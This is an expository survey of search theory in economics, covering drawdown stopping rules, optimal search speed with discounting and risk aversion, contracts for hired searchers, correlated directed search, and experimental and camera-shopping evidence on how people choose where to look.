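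Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) argue in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that generating answers one at a time is far from optimal when users are waiting. Their method generates at most two batches, requesting the second only if the best score from the first is below a threshold. It lowers that threshold when the first batch was slow, because the second will probably be slow too. In simulations, the method reached the same score as generating a fixed number of answers, with a lower combined total of computation and delay.

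## Search speed, impatience and risk aversion

So far the searcher has moved along the path at a fixed speed, but often she can choose her speed. A mining company can hire more crews and cover more of the vein in a year, and a drug company can recruit more patients for a trial. In the full model of Urgun and Yariv, the searcher sets her speed σ at every moment and pays c(σ) per unit of time. Greater speed costs more, and each further increase costs at least as much as the last.

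### Choosing a speed without discounting

A searcher who doesn't discount cares about what it costs to explore a given stretch of the path, not about how long it takes. If she stops at a drawdown of d, she expects a record of d and a search that lasts d²/σ². Her expected payoff is therefore

d − d²c(σ)/σ²

Whatever d she uses, she should choose the σ that makes c(σ)/σ² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

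σc′(σ) = 2c(σ)

where c′ is the rate at which the cost rises with speed. Neither the record nor the latest value appears in this condition, so she keeps the same speed throughout. If she sped up or slowed down in response to news, she would pay more than necessary for some of the ground. The drawdown rule stays as it was, with the chosen σ and its cost.

Suppose the company exploring the vein pays $250,000 a year for its camp, and drilling costs another $250,000 a year times the square of its speed in kilometres per year. At one kilometre a year, it pays $500,000 a kilometre, as before. It pays $625,000 a kilometre at half that speed, because the camp stays open longer, and the same at twice that speed, because drilling each kilometre costs more. Either speed lowers its expected profit from $2 million to $1.6 million.

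Urgun and Yariv's main example is the exponential cost c(σ) = e^(bσ), where a higher b makes the cost rise faster with speed. The condition becomes bσ = 2, so the best speed is 2/b, and the search is worth 1/(e²b²), or about 0.135/b².

As evidence of constant speed, they cite mineral exploration, where standard practice since the 1950s has been to fix the pace and depth of sampling in advance, and research that favours testing the same number of patients at each dose of a drug. These practices fit the result, but they would also suit anyone who wants comparable samples or a simple plan, so they are weak evidence that the searchers are minimizing c(σ)/σ².

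A team's search speed also stays constant as long as its membership does not change. Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2022), in *Collective Progress*, study searchers who explore one path together and jointly determine the speed. Each searcher leaves when the drawdown reaches a personal limit. The order of departures is known from the start, but their timing depends on the path.

### The published claims about impatience

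Urgun and Yariv added discounting in 2021, so that the searcher maximizes

E[e^(−rτ) × M at time τ − discounted search costs up to τ]

where r is the discount rate. They make two claims about her best policy.

First, the searcher's speed is U-shaped. She moves at the undiscounted speed when she is at her record or about to quit, and more slowly in between. They argue that a searcher halfway between these points has a long wait before anything happens, so she puts more weight on the immediate cost of speed. They connect this with the goal-gradient hypothesis, the 1930s psychological idea that effort increases as a goal gets closer.

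The second claim is that she still follows a drawdown rule of constant size, and that this size falls as r rises. The abstract of Urgun and Yariv's final version (2025) still describes the speed as U-shaped, and Urgun's *Research Statement* restates the drawdown result for searchers who discount.

The U-shape and the constant drawdown do not follow from the objective above, and the standard recursive equation contradicts both.

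### Why a large record makes delay expensive

Without discounting, the drawdown is constant because raising every value by some amount raises the payoff by the same amount. With discounting, the payoff rises by less the later the company stops. If every site in the vein were worth $10 million more, a company that stopped today would gain $10 million, but at a discount rate of 5 per cent a company that stopped in a year would gain only about $9.5 million. A company with a better record therefore loses more by waiting to collect it.

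*Optimal Stopping for Systems Driven by the Brownian Sheet* (2026) recalls a standard problem that shows how strong this effect can be. Discounting is the only cost, and the searcher collects the latest value instead of the record. She should stop as soon as the value reaches a fixed level, because beyond it she would lose more through delay than she could expect to gain by continuing. For the vein, with a discount rate of 5 per cent and a search speed of one kilometre a year, that level is $6.3 million.

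Urgun and Yariv's formula for the drawdown also gives different results depending on the unit of money. The drawdown d enters the formula through the product d√(r/2), and nothing cancels the unit. For the vein at 5 per cent, a company would quit after a fall of $2.9 million if it counts in millions, but after a fall of about $31,000 if it counts in thousands.

### The best speed with discounting

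Let V again be the expected payoff from searching optimally from now on. While it is worth continuing, the gain from the path's movement must cover both the search cost and the interest lost on V:

½σ² × (second derivative of V with respect to X) = c(σ) + rV

The best σ makes (c(σ) + rV)/σ² as small as possible, which requires

σc′(σ)/2 − c(σ) = rV

Delay therefore acts like an extra overhead of rV per unit of time. The company with a camp has a reason to hurry because the camp costs money every year, and it has a second reason if the search is valuable, because delay postpones that value. For the cost function in the example, its best speed is √(1 + 4rV) kilometres a year.

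Between the quitting level and the record, V rises steadily with the latest value X. The searcher should therefore be slowest when she is about to quit and fastest at her record. She should also go faster as the record improves, and never more slowly than a searcher who doesn't discount. The link with the goal-gradient hypothesis partly holds, since she speeds up as she approaches a new record but not as she approaches the end of the search.

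### The quitting level with discounting

The quitting level is easiest to derive at a fixed speed. The conditions are the same as without discounting: V equals M at the quitting level g and is flat there. The solution of the recursive equation is then

V = (M + c/r) cosh(k(X − g)) − c/r, with k = √(2r)/σ

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a U-shaped curve whose lowest value is 1. At the record, V must again be insensitive to a slight rise in M alone. This gives

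g′ = 1/[(M + c/r) k tanh(k(M − g))]

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when the argument is small.

If the drawdown were constant, the quitting level would rise one for one with the record, so g′ would be 1 at every M. But with M − g fixed, the right-hand side falls as M rises, so no constant drawdown can solve the equation. The solution that the searcher should use has a drawdown that shrinks as her record grows. Once the record is large, it is approximately

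σ²/(2(c + rM))

This is the undiscounted formula with the interest on the record added to the search cost.

The table shows the vein example when the company can also choose its search speed. The last row uses Urgun and Yariv's formulas, with money in millions.

| | Speed when about to quit (km a year) | Speed at the record (km a year) | Fall before quitting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, any record | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
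| 5 per cent, record of 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| 5 per cent, record of $10 million | 1.73 | 1.79 | 2.2 |
| 5 per cent, record of $20 million | 2.24 | 2.27 | 1.7 |
| Published formulas at 5 per cent, any record | 1.00, falling to 0.91 halfway | 1.00 | 2.9 |

Search speed depends much more on the record than on where the current value lies between the record and the quitting level. A company with a $20 million site should explore about twice as fast as one that has found nothing, and give up after a fall from the record about half as large.

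One part of the published claim is correct, namely that a more impatient searcher quits after a smaller fall at any given record. Her record is never negative, so a search worth continuing at a high discount rate is worth at least as much at a lower one.

### Where the derivation goes wrong

The appendix to the 2024 manuscript uses a standard and valid method, treating discounting as a constant risk that the search is cut off and yields nothing. The recursive equation that Urgun and Yariv first derive this way is correct, but the term rV changes sign when they rearrange it, making the right-hand side c − rV.

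They then calculate the value of the search from the chances of reaching the next record or the quitting level, using the chances for a search that is never cut off. As a result, they discount the costs before that point but not the payoff at it. This gives the searcher a reason to postpone spending and no reason to hurry, which is why her speed dips in the middle. They also later infer that two functions are equal at every point because their integrals are equal.

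No assumption in the manuscript or its supplement removes the conflict. The supplement, Urgun and Yariv (2023), *Supplementary Materials for "Contiguous Search"*, considers a searcher whose only cost is impatience, and replaces the discounted record with its logarithm, ln M − rτ. This changes the problem because a policy that maximizes the expected logarithm need not maximize the expected discounted record. Even with the logarithm, the equation for the quitting level gives a drawdown that changes with the record.

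The drawdown would again be constant if the searcher could use her best find while looking for a better one. If a company already earns rM a year from its best site, further search doesn't delay that income. With r at 5 per cent and a fixed speed of one kilometre a year, it should then quit after a fall of $3.8 million, whatever its record. This assumption would not restore the U-shape, because a company that could choose its speed would still go fastest at the record and slowest when about to quit.

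### Risk aversion and drift

Risk aversion also makes the tolerated fall depend on the record. Suppose the searcher doesn't discount, and her final record is worth u(M) to her, where each further increase in M adds less than the one before. She still subtracts her search costs in full. Her best speed is unchanged, because she still wants to explore each stretch as cheaply as possible. But a slightly higher record is now worth u′(M) per unit instead of 1, so the equation for the quitting level becomes

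g′ = u′(M)σ²/(2c(M − g))

When u′ changes slowly, the drawdown is close to u′(M)σ²/(2c), so it shrinks roughly in line with the value of a further improvement. If u is logarithmic, for example, doubling an already large record roughly halves the drawdown she will accept. An exact solution is harder to find because the equation is an Abel equation of the second kind. Such equations have no known general solution, though Urgun and Yariv solve this one for some standard utility functions.

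They also state that, with one such family of functions, there is always a record so high that the searcher stops as soon as she reaches it. This can't be right if a higher record is still worth something to her. As before, a short enough further search from a new record is then worth more to her than it costs, so her tolerance for a fall can approach zero but never reach it.

Upward drift makes the searcher tolerate a larger fall before stopping. If values rise by μ per unit of time on average and μ is less than c, the best drawdown is σ² ln(c/(c − μ))/(2μ). *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives this formula and applies it to entrepreneurs who believe in a drift that does not exist. A company that wrongly expected the vein to improve by $250,000 a kilometre would accept a fall of $5.5 million instead of $4 million. It would find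 better sites, worth $5.5 million on average instead of $4 million, but its expected profit would drop from $2 million to $1.7 million.

### Hired searchers

The owner of a project often pays someone else to search, as when an investor finances a mining team or a university licenses an invention to a company that develops it. Urgun and Yariv consider an employer who can see whether her agent is still searching, but not how fast he searches or what he finds along the way. She pays him a wage w per unit of time and a share α of the final record. He pays the search costs, and neither discounts the future.

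The agent's expected payoff at a drawdown of d is

αd − (c(σ) − w)d²/σ²

He chooses his speed to minimize (c(σ) − w)/σ², so it depends on the wage but not on his share. The share affects only when he quits, which is at a drawdown of

ασ²/(2(c(σ) − w))

With independent normal draws, by contrast, the agent's choice of σ depends on both the wage and the share, and the best contract is much harder to find.

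For the exponential cost, write s for bσ. To make the agent choose a given s, the employer must set the wage at e^s(1 − s/2). The best share to go with it is s/(2 + s), and her expected payoff is then

s²e^(−s)/(2b²(2 + s))

This is largest when s² + s = 4, which gives s = 1.56, a share of 0.438 and a wage of about 1.04.

| | Searching alone | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2/b | 1.56/b |
| Drawdown and expected record | 0.271/b² | 0.144/b² |
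| Expected duration | 0.018/b² | 0.0085/b² |
| Total expected payoff | 0.135/b² | 0.103/b² |

The agent receives about 30 per cent of the total payoff, and the contract loses about 24 per cent of what a lone searcher would earn. (Urgun and Yariv print 0.126/b² for the hired agent's expected record and 0.007/b² for the duration, which don't match their own formulas, but their payoffs are correct.)

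The hired agent is slower than a lone searcher because the wage covers part of the cost of each day, so he has less reason to finish a stretch quickly. The manuscript's introduction correctly states that he is slower, but a sentence in the section on exponential costs says that he is faster and that higher wages speed him up.

His lower speed causes only about 7 per cent of the loss, and quitting too soon causes the rest. He bears most of the search costs but receives less than half of any improvement, so he accepts only about half the fall that a lone searcher would.

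The wage reduces this problem slightly by making the agent willing to search further before he quits. Without a wage, the employer's best offer would be a share of one half. The agent would then search at the efficient speed of 2/b but quit even sooner, and the employer would earn about 0.068/b² instead of 0.072/b².

A wage can also encourage the agent to search too slowly. At speeds close to zero, searching costs him about 1 per unit of time, less than the wage of 1.04. If he could go that slowly, he would do best to collect the wage forever. The contract therefore works only if the employer can rule out speeds below about 0.05/b.

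The size of the loss depends on the cost function. In the 2020 version, Urgun and Yariv reported a loss of one ninth for linear search costs. That figure relies on the same condition for the agent's speed, but with linear costs it gives his worst speed instead of his best.

The loss would disappear if the employer could sell the project to the agent, who would then bear all the costs and keep the full value of the discovery. Urgun and Yariv rule this out because many hired searchers cannot buy what they are searching for. Estate agents, for example, don't usually buy the houses their clients want, and researchers can rarely buy their laboratories.

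## Choosing where to look among similar options

The searcher in Urgun and Yariv's model explores a path in order from one end and decides only how fast to go and when to quit. Many searchers can also choose where to look next. A mining company can skip a poor stretch of a vein, and a shopper who dislikes a cheap camera can go straight to an expensive one. Economists call this directed search. Pandora's rule solves it when the options are independent. When similar options have similar values, nobody has found the best policy for the general case, but researchers have solved simpler versions and proved that some places are never worth searching.

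### Forecasts between and beyond the known points

Suppose the company with the mineral vein can drill single holes wherever it likes. The vein is 8 kilometres long, and its change in value over a kilometre has a standard deviation σ of $2 million, as before. The start is worth $0. The company drills at kilometre 4 and finds a site worth $3 million.

Beyond kilometre 4, the company's forecasts are the same as if it were exploring in order. It expects $3 million everywhere, and the variance of the forecast is σ² times the distance from the hole. Between the start and the hole, it knows the values at both ends. Mathematicians call such a stretch a Brownian bridge, and Callander (2008), in *Searching for Good Policies*, gives the formulas for it. The forecast lies on the straight line between the two known values. If the known points are a and b, the variance at a point x between them is

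σ² × (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

This is zero at each end and largest midway. Each forecast depends only on the nearest known point on each side, so the value at the start no longer affects any forecast beyond kilometre 4.

The last column of the table shows how much, on average, one more hole would raise the company's record of $3 million, before subtracting the cost of drilling.

| Kilometre | Forecast ($ million) | Standard deviation | Expected gain from one hole |
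|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.73 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

If the company can afford only one more hole, it should drill at the far end of the vein. Within the first 4 kilometres, the best place is about kilometre 3.2, closer to the good site, rather than the midpoint, where the company knows least.

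If the vein were endless and every hole cost the same, there would be no best place to drill. The expected gain beyond the last hole grows with the square root of the distance from it, so the company could always do better by drilling further away. Models of directed search avoid this problem by limiting the number of options or by having the searcher look for a target instead of a maximum.

### Why the full problem is unsolved

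The table covers a single hole. If the company may drill several, it also has to consider what it would learn from each hole about the surrounding ground. How useful that information is depends on where the company would drill next.

When the company had to explore in order, it needed to remember only the record and the latest value. Now it can return to any stretch it has skipped, and its forecasts there depend on the holes at either end, so it has to remember the location and value of every hole. With 100 positions and ten possible values at each, five holes can leave the company in any of more than seven trillion states of knowledge. A recursive equation like Weitzman's would need a value for each state.

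A computer can still do the calculation when there are very few options. Hodgson and Lewis (2020), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, solve an example with three products priced at 2, 3 and 4. A shopper must buy one of them and pays 0.4 to inspect each. She expects the more expensive products to be better value, with forecasts of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 after subtracting the price. If the products were independent, she would always inspect them from the most expensive to the cheapest until she found one good enough.

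In the correlated version, the values of products next to each other in price have a correlation of 0.29, while the values of the cheapest and most expensive products are almost uncorrelated. The shopper still starts with the most expensive product. If its value is moderate, she inspects the middle-priced product next. If its value is −1, her forecast for the middle-priced product falls from 0.9 to 0.27, while her forecast for the cheapest stays at about 0.59, so she skips the middle-priced product and inspects the cheapest.

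Hodgson and Lewis mention an earlier study that handled five products by calculating values for some states and interpolating between them. Their own data cover more than 300 products, far too many for this approach.

In their 2026 survey of correlated learning, Bardhi and Callander show that economists have nevertheless applied such models to many topics besides search, including communication, competition between innovating firms, and problems in which an option has many attributes. Researchers who want definite results about where to search have shortened the searcher's horizon, assumed that she plans for the worst case, or settled for numerical approximations.

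### Searchers with short horizons

Callander's 2008 paper is about governments that learn by trying policies. A Brownian path links each policy on a left–right line to its outcome. The path has a known drift μ, so voters know which direction is likely to help, but they know the outcomes only of policies they have tried. Their loss is the squared distance between the outcome and their ideal, 0. At each election they think only about the next term. Both candidates offer the policy that the median voter prefers, so the problem becomes one person's decision.

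For an untried policy, the expected loss is the square of the forecast outcome plus its variance. Suppose the present policy produces an outcome of 5, each step to the right lowers the outcome by 1 on average, and the variance is 4 per step. A move of t steps has an expected loss of

(5 − t)² + 4t

This is smallest at t = 3, where the forecast is 2 and the loss is 16, compared with 25 for staying put. Voters stop short of 0 because the last two steps would add more to the loss through risk than they would remove by bringing the forecast closer to 0. In general, voters aim for an outcome of σ²/(2|μ|), which is 2 here. If the present outcome is already that close to 0, they keep the current policy.

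What they do next depends on the outcome of the new policy.

| Outcome three steps to the right | Next decision |
|---|---|
| 4 | Move 2 steps further right |
| 1.5 | Keep the new policy for good |
| −1.5 | Turn back and try 2.6 steps from the old policy |
| −4 | Turn back and try 1.7 steps from the old policy |
| 8 | Return to the old policy for good |

Voters accept 1.5 but not −1.5, although the two are equally far from 0. After an outcome of −1.5, they know that some policy between the two they have tried gives an outcome of 0. The forecast falls steeply between those policies, and the known outcomes at both ends limit the uncertainty, so another experiment carries little risk. From then on, voters search only between policies with outcomes on opposite sides of 0. With each experiment, the forecast between those policies becomes steeper, and an outcome has to be closer to 0 for voters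 to accept it.

If the outcome is 8, voters stop experimenting altogether. Moving another 6 steps would bring the forecast back to 2, but the expected loss would be 28. The old policy's loss is only 25, so they return to it. Repeating it teaches them nothing new, so they keep it forever, even though they know a perfect policy exists. In Callander's simulations with these parameters, policy got stuck in this or a similar way in 17 per cent to half of cases, depending on the starting outcome. Voters could even benefit from a worse start. Their average final loss was much lower when the first outcome was 10 than when it was 5, because they were less likely to settle for a mediocre result or go back to where they began.

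Patience would make voters more willing to experiment, but as long as they discount the future at all, they still get stuck with some probability. Unlike the mining company, which pays a fee for each hole and can ignore the bad ones, voters have to live with the outcome of every experiment for a term.

Callander's 2011 article applies the Brownian model to new products. The resulting pattern shares features with the product life cycle that marketing researchers describe.

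In *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2016), searchers live for two periods, so they look a little further ahead. Trying a radically new technology also makes similar ones cheaper to try, so a successful leap improves the immediate prospects for experiments. In the longer term it reduces the value of experimenting, so later searchers take incremental steps. Those steps gradually use up the potential of nearby technologies, which may set off another round of leaps.

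On a line, a searcher can forecast the value of a new point from the two nearest known points alone. Bardhi and Callander (2026), in *Recombinant Search*, extend the Brownian model to ideas that combine several fields, and find that a forecast for a new idea then generally depends on every idea anyone has explored. Researchers in the model are again short-lived, and at the frontier they do best to advance in one field at a time, combining a new idea from that field with a familiar one from another. Bardhi and Callander report similar patterns in patents, drug discovery and scientific citations.

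### Planning for the worst case

A searcher who plans far ahead is easier to analyse if she does not use probabilities. *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2023) models a searcher who knows only that neighbouring options cannot differ by more than a certain amount, and who judges each plan by its worst possible result. She also loses if she leaves a much better option undiscovered. Malladi's example is a startup whose strong competitor may discover the best design.

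Suppose the designs lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and each can have any quality from 0 to 100. The startup has one design, at 50 on the scale, with a quality of 50. Each further test costs 5, and the startup loses 1 for every point by which the best design beats its own. The startup's best plan depends on how fast quality can change along the scale.

| Largest change in quality per unit of the scale | Best number of tests | Largest possible gap after testing | Gap plus cost of tests |
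|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When quality changes slowly between similar designs, no design can be much better than the one the startup has. When it changes fast, a handful of tests would reveal too little about the other designs to be worth the money. The startup tests most when quality changes almost fast enough to make it give up. Malladi proves that, for any constant search cost, the searcher plans more searches as the options become harder to predict, and then abruptly plans none.

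The tests in the table are fixed plans, like Stigler's fixed number of visits, but the startup loses nothing by starting from one. In the worst case, every test finds a quality of exactly 50. The startup then has neither a better design nor a reason to rule out nearby designs, so a plan that reacts to results does no better than a fixed plan. Malladi proves that the best policy is to find the best fixed plan, carry out its first step, and then make a new plan based on the result. When all searches cost the same, a computer can do this quickly.

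The startup places its tests so that every untested design is close to a tested one. This is a concrete case of Weitzman's suggestion that a box is more attractive if opening it gives information about other boxes. In Malladi's model, that information is most valuable in the middle of a large unexplored stretch that could still hold something good. But the rule is better suited to a searcher who fears missing the best option than to one who wants a good result on average.

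### Where a searcher should never look

In January 2026, Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov return to a searcher who maximizes her expected result, plans as far ahead as necessary and knows the probabilities. They prove where she will not look, but do not find her best policy.

In the model of Morozov and colleagues, a searcher's options are positions in a row, each with a hidden prize between 0 and 100 cents. The prizes follow a random walk in which neighbours differ by at most L cents. Every look costs the same. If she finds a prize of q at one position, the prize d positions away can be at most q + Ld. The maximum possible prize at a position is the lowest of these limits over all the prizes she has seen, capped at 100. Morozov and colleagues define the search window as the positions where this maximum is at least as high as the best prize she has found so far. They prove that she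 never looks outside it.

Suppose she has found 30 cents at position 20, 70 cents at position 50 and 40 cents at position 75. Her record is 70.

| Position | Prize | Positions ruled out if L = 5 | Positions ruled out if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 13 to 27 | 17 to 23 |
| 50 | 70 | None | None |
| 75 | 40 | 70 to 80 | 73 to 77 |

With L = 5, position 24 can hold at most 30 + 4 × 5 = 50 cents, so using her last look there would waste it. If she has more looks left, position 24 might still be worth checking, because a find too small to win may help her choose where to look next. The oil company with two neighbouring plots drilled the small one first for this reason.

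Looking at position 24 would teach her nothing new about the positions to the left of 20. In a random walk, once she knows the prize at 20, the prizes to its right give no further information about those to its left. Looking at 24 may teach her something about positions 28 to 49, which are in the window, but only by helping her predict the prize at 28. If she looks at 28 instead, she learns at least as much about those positions for the same fee, and 28 may itself match her record.

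She would learn less about positions 21 to 27, but she has no use for that knowledge. Her record can only rise and the limits can only fall, so a position that has left the window never comes back. The proof combines these steps by induction. The searcher's last look must be inside the window. If all her later looks will be inside it, information about positions outside is worthless to her, so her present look should be inside too.

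The argument requires equal fees. The oil company started with the small plot only because drilling there was much cheaper. The theorem also doesn't narrow the search on a Brownian path. Any unexplored point there could hold any value, so the window always covers the whole path.

On the other hand, we can apply the theorem knowing very little about the searcher, because the window depends only on L and the prizes she has found. She should stay inside it even if she is wrong about how likely the different changes are, dislikes risk, or plans only a few looks ahead. In 1978, Herbert Simon suggested that a searcher could skip a region if its best possible value was below another region's worst possible value. Here, she can compare the region with a prize she already holds.

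The theorem rules out 26 of the 100 positions in the example with L = 5, but it does not determine where in the window she should look or when she should stop. Knowing more about the shape of the row can narrow the search much further. If the prizes rise to a single peak and then fall, the peak must be between 20 and 75, and the window shrinks to positions 28 to 69.

### An experiment with 100 hidden prizes

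Because the theorem requires so little, it could be tested on people unfamiliar with random walks. Between August and October 2024, Morozov and colleagues recruited 2,497 participants on the survey platform Prolific. In each of 25 tasks, a participant faced a row of 100 positions, each with a hidden prize, and paid 5 cents for every prize they revealed. The payoff for a task was the best prize revealed minus the fees. Participants received $3 and a bonus of up to $2 based on two tasks drawn at random.

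The researchers assigned each participant to one of five treatments, which differed in what participants knew about the prizes.

| Treatment | What participants knew |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Any position could hold any prize up to $1 |
| High Variability | Neighbouring prizes differed by at most 10 cents |
| Low Variability | Neighbouring prizes differed by at most 5 cents |
| Sweet Spot | As in High Variability, and the prizes had a single peak |
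| Known Maximum | As in High Variability, and at least one position held $1 |

In the High and Low Variability treatments combined, participants moved 34 positions on average after finding less than 20 cents, and only 3 after finding more than 80 cents. Morozov and colleagues see this as evidence that people took the correlation into account.

The short moves after good prizes are much stronger evidence than the long moves after poor ones. Two different positions picked at random from a row of 100 are about 34 positions apart on average, so the moves after poor prizes are about as long as random jumps, while the moves of 3 positions after good prizes are far shorter. But the theorem only permits these short moves. It does require a searcher to leave the area of a poor prize, though a single poor prize never forces her to move more than 10 positions if L is 10, or 20 if L is 5.

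The comparison between treatments shows how much of this behaviour came from what participants had been told.

| Treatment | Average move after a prize below 20 cents | Extra distance for each 10 cents less in the last prize |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 31 | 0.9 |
| High Variability | 33 | 3.9 |
| Low Variability | 38 | 4.9 |

The differences are in the direction the theorem suggests, since a smaller L makes a poor prize rule out more of its surroundings. But participants also moved further after poor prizes in the Unrestricted treatment, where one prize gave no information about the next. The effect was about a fifth as large as in the other two treatments, and it appeared even in the first few tasks and among people who answered every question about the instructions correctly. This did not hurt them, because every order is equally good when positions are independent and identical. But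 it suggests that some people stay near good finds and leave bad ones out of habit, or see patterns that are not there. The best evidence that participants used the information is therefore the difference between treatments, not the pattern within any one of them.

The Sweet Spot treatment gives a sharper test, because a searcher who moves to the right and finds a lower prize knows that the peak cannot be any further right and should turn back. In 93 per cent of the tasks where the prize dropped at least once, participants turned back after every drop. In the High Variability treatment, where there could be several peaks and turning back was not always correct, the figure was 57 per cent.

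Across the four treatments with correlation, only 3.7 per cent of looks were outside the search window, but the window often covered most of the row, so even a careless searcher would rarely have missed it. Morozov and colleagues therefore compared participants with a searcher who picks positions at random. When they grouped the looks by window size, participants generally made less than a third as many of these mistakes as the random searcher would. More than half of the participants made no mistakes, while a tenth made over 60 per cent of the total. Mistakes became less common with practice, and many were only just outside the window.

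### When participants stopped

In the Known Maximum treatment, finding a poor prize can be a reason to continue. Since neighbouring prizes differ by at most 10 cents, a prize of 20 cents at position 50 means that the $1 cannot be anywhere from 43 to 57. Each poor prize narrows down where the $1 can be, whereas in the High Variability treatment it may mean that all the prizes are low. Morozov and colleagues prove that, after the same finds, continuing is worth at least as much to a searcher who knows that the $1 exists as to one who doesn't.

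Participants behaved accordingly. To compare people with similar finds, the researchers revealed one to four random positions at the start of 12 of the tasks. Participants who knew about the $1 were less likely to stop, especially when their best prize was between 50 and 80 cents. The prize at which they were willing to stop also rose as they searched, though part of this rise may occur because people with higher standards search for longer and so make up more of those still searching. They went back to an earlier prize in only 14 per cent of tasks.

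The experiment is a better test of where people look than of when they stop. The theorem identifies certain choices of where to look as mistakes, but the best time to stop depends on how likely the different prizes are, which participants did not know. The results therefore show that people adjusted their stopping in the right direction, but not whether they searched too much or too little. They also don't test the drawdown rule for search in a fixed order, because a participant who found a poor prize could go to the other end of the row for 5 cents, while a prospector who has to follow the vein must pay for the whole stretch in between.

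Participants also had the advantage of knowing exactly how similar neighbouring prizes were. Shoppers usually have to work this out for themselves.

### Camera shoppers

In *Zooming In on Choice* (2016), Bronnenberg, Kim and Mela followed 967 people who shopped for digital cameras online between August and December 2010. Hodgson and Lewis use the same data, which cover 357 products described by price, zoom, resolution and display size. The shoppers looked at 5.6 products on average and usually didn't find the one they bought until near the end of their search.

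As shoppers searched, they looked at cameras more and more like the one they eventually bought, and considered a narrower range of prices. The price difference between successive cameras also shrank, from about 60 per cent of a standard deviation early in a search to below 50 per cent by the end. Under Pandora's rule the search order is fixed, so a shopper has no reason to close in on the product she will buy.

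Narrowing alone does not show that shoppers learn from what they find, so Hodgson and Lewis test whether shoppers jump to less similar cameras after a disappointment. They cannot observe what a shopper thought of a camera, so they identify cameras that people who looked at them bought less often than cameras with similar features. Such a camera probably has a flaw that shoppers see only on its page. After looking at one, shoppers took larger steps to their next camera, as they should if they had concluded that similar cameras would disappoint them too.

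Morozov and colleagues point out that many online shops recommend products with algorithms that gradually learn a customer's taste. A shopper who just clicks on each recommendation may then seem to be learning when the algorithm is doing it for her. The experiment had no recommendations, so its results make it more plausible that shoppers can search this way, but they cannot show how much of the pattern in the camera data comes from the shoppers themselves.

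To measure what learning is worth, Hodgson and Lewis fit a model in which the values of similar cameras are correlated. In the 2020 version, the shopper considers only how much the next look could improve on her best find so far. This rule is optimal when products are independent, equally uncertain and equally costly to inspect, and it is nearly optimal in their three-product example. Looking only one step ahead earned almost nothing on a path explored in tiny steps, but a camera shopper can jump to a product that might be much better, so a single look can be worth its cost. The published version, Hodgson and Lewis (2025), uses approximate dynamic programming and neural networks so that the shopper can plan ahead without an exact value for every possible series of finds.

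Hodgson and Lewis's main estimate, the same in both versions of the paper, is that shoppers' welfare would be 12 per cent lower if they could not draw conclusions from one camera about others. In the 2020 version, shoppers who did not learn had to search about 25 per cent longer to do as well as those who did. Without learning, the 2020 model could not reproduce either the narrowing or the jumps.

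Learning also makes shoppers vulnerable to misleading examples. In the simulations, recommending a camera that was better than similar ones could lower shoppers' final welfare by up to 2.5 per cent, because it drew them towards the similar but worse ones. The most helpful recommendations were typical products from crowded parts of the market. Recommending several products helped if they came from different parts of the market. A platform may have aims other than helping shoppers, such as steering them to a particular product or keeping them on the site.

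### What assuming independence does to estimated search costs

Most empirical studies of search assume that options are independent. Economists use models with this assumption to estimate search costs from when people stop searching, and correlation between options can distort the estimates.

Suppose a shopper is considering two cameras. After its price, the first is worth either 10 or 0 to her and the second either 8 or 0, with equal probability in each case. Buying nothing is worth 0. She inspects the first camera, finds that it is worth 0, and stops without inspecting the second. An economist who assumes the cameras are independent would infer that each look costs her between 4 and 5, because the first look was worth 5 to her and the second would have been worth 4. But if the cameras are so similar that the second has only a 10 per cent chance of being good once the first has failed, the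 second look is worth just 0.8, and she would behave the same way if each look cost her 1.

Morozov and colleagues warn about this error, in which a lack of promising options is mistaken for a high search cost. An economist can also make the opposite error and underestimate search costs. Suppose a prize of 10 is certain to be in one of two boxes. A searcher who finds the first box empty will open the second at any cost up to 10. If each box costs 6 to open, she will open both if necessary, but an economist who assumes that each box independently holds the prize with probability ½ will conclude that opening a box costs her at most 5.

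Assuming independence can also distort estimates of what shoppers like. Under Pandora's rule, a product that shoppers tend to inspect first has a high reservation value, so an economist may infer that they find it attractive. When products are correlated, shoppers may instead inspect that product first because it helps them decide where to look next. Morozov and colleagues do not measure how large these errors are in published estimates. Correcting them requires a model of what shoppers believe about similar products. Hodgson and Lewis had to estimate those beliefs from the same series of clicks they used to estimate tastes and search costs.
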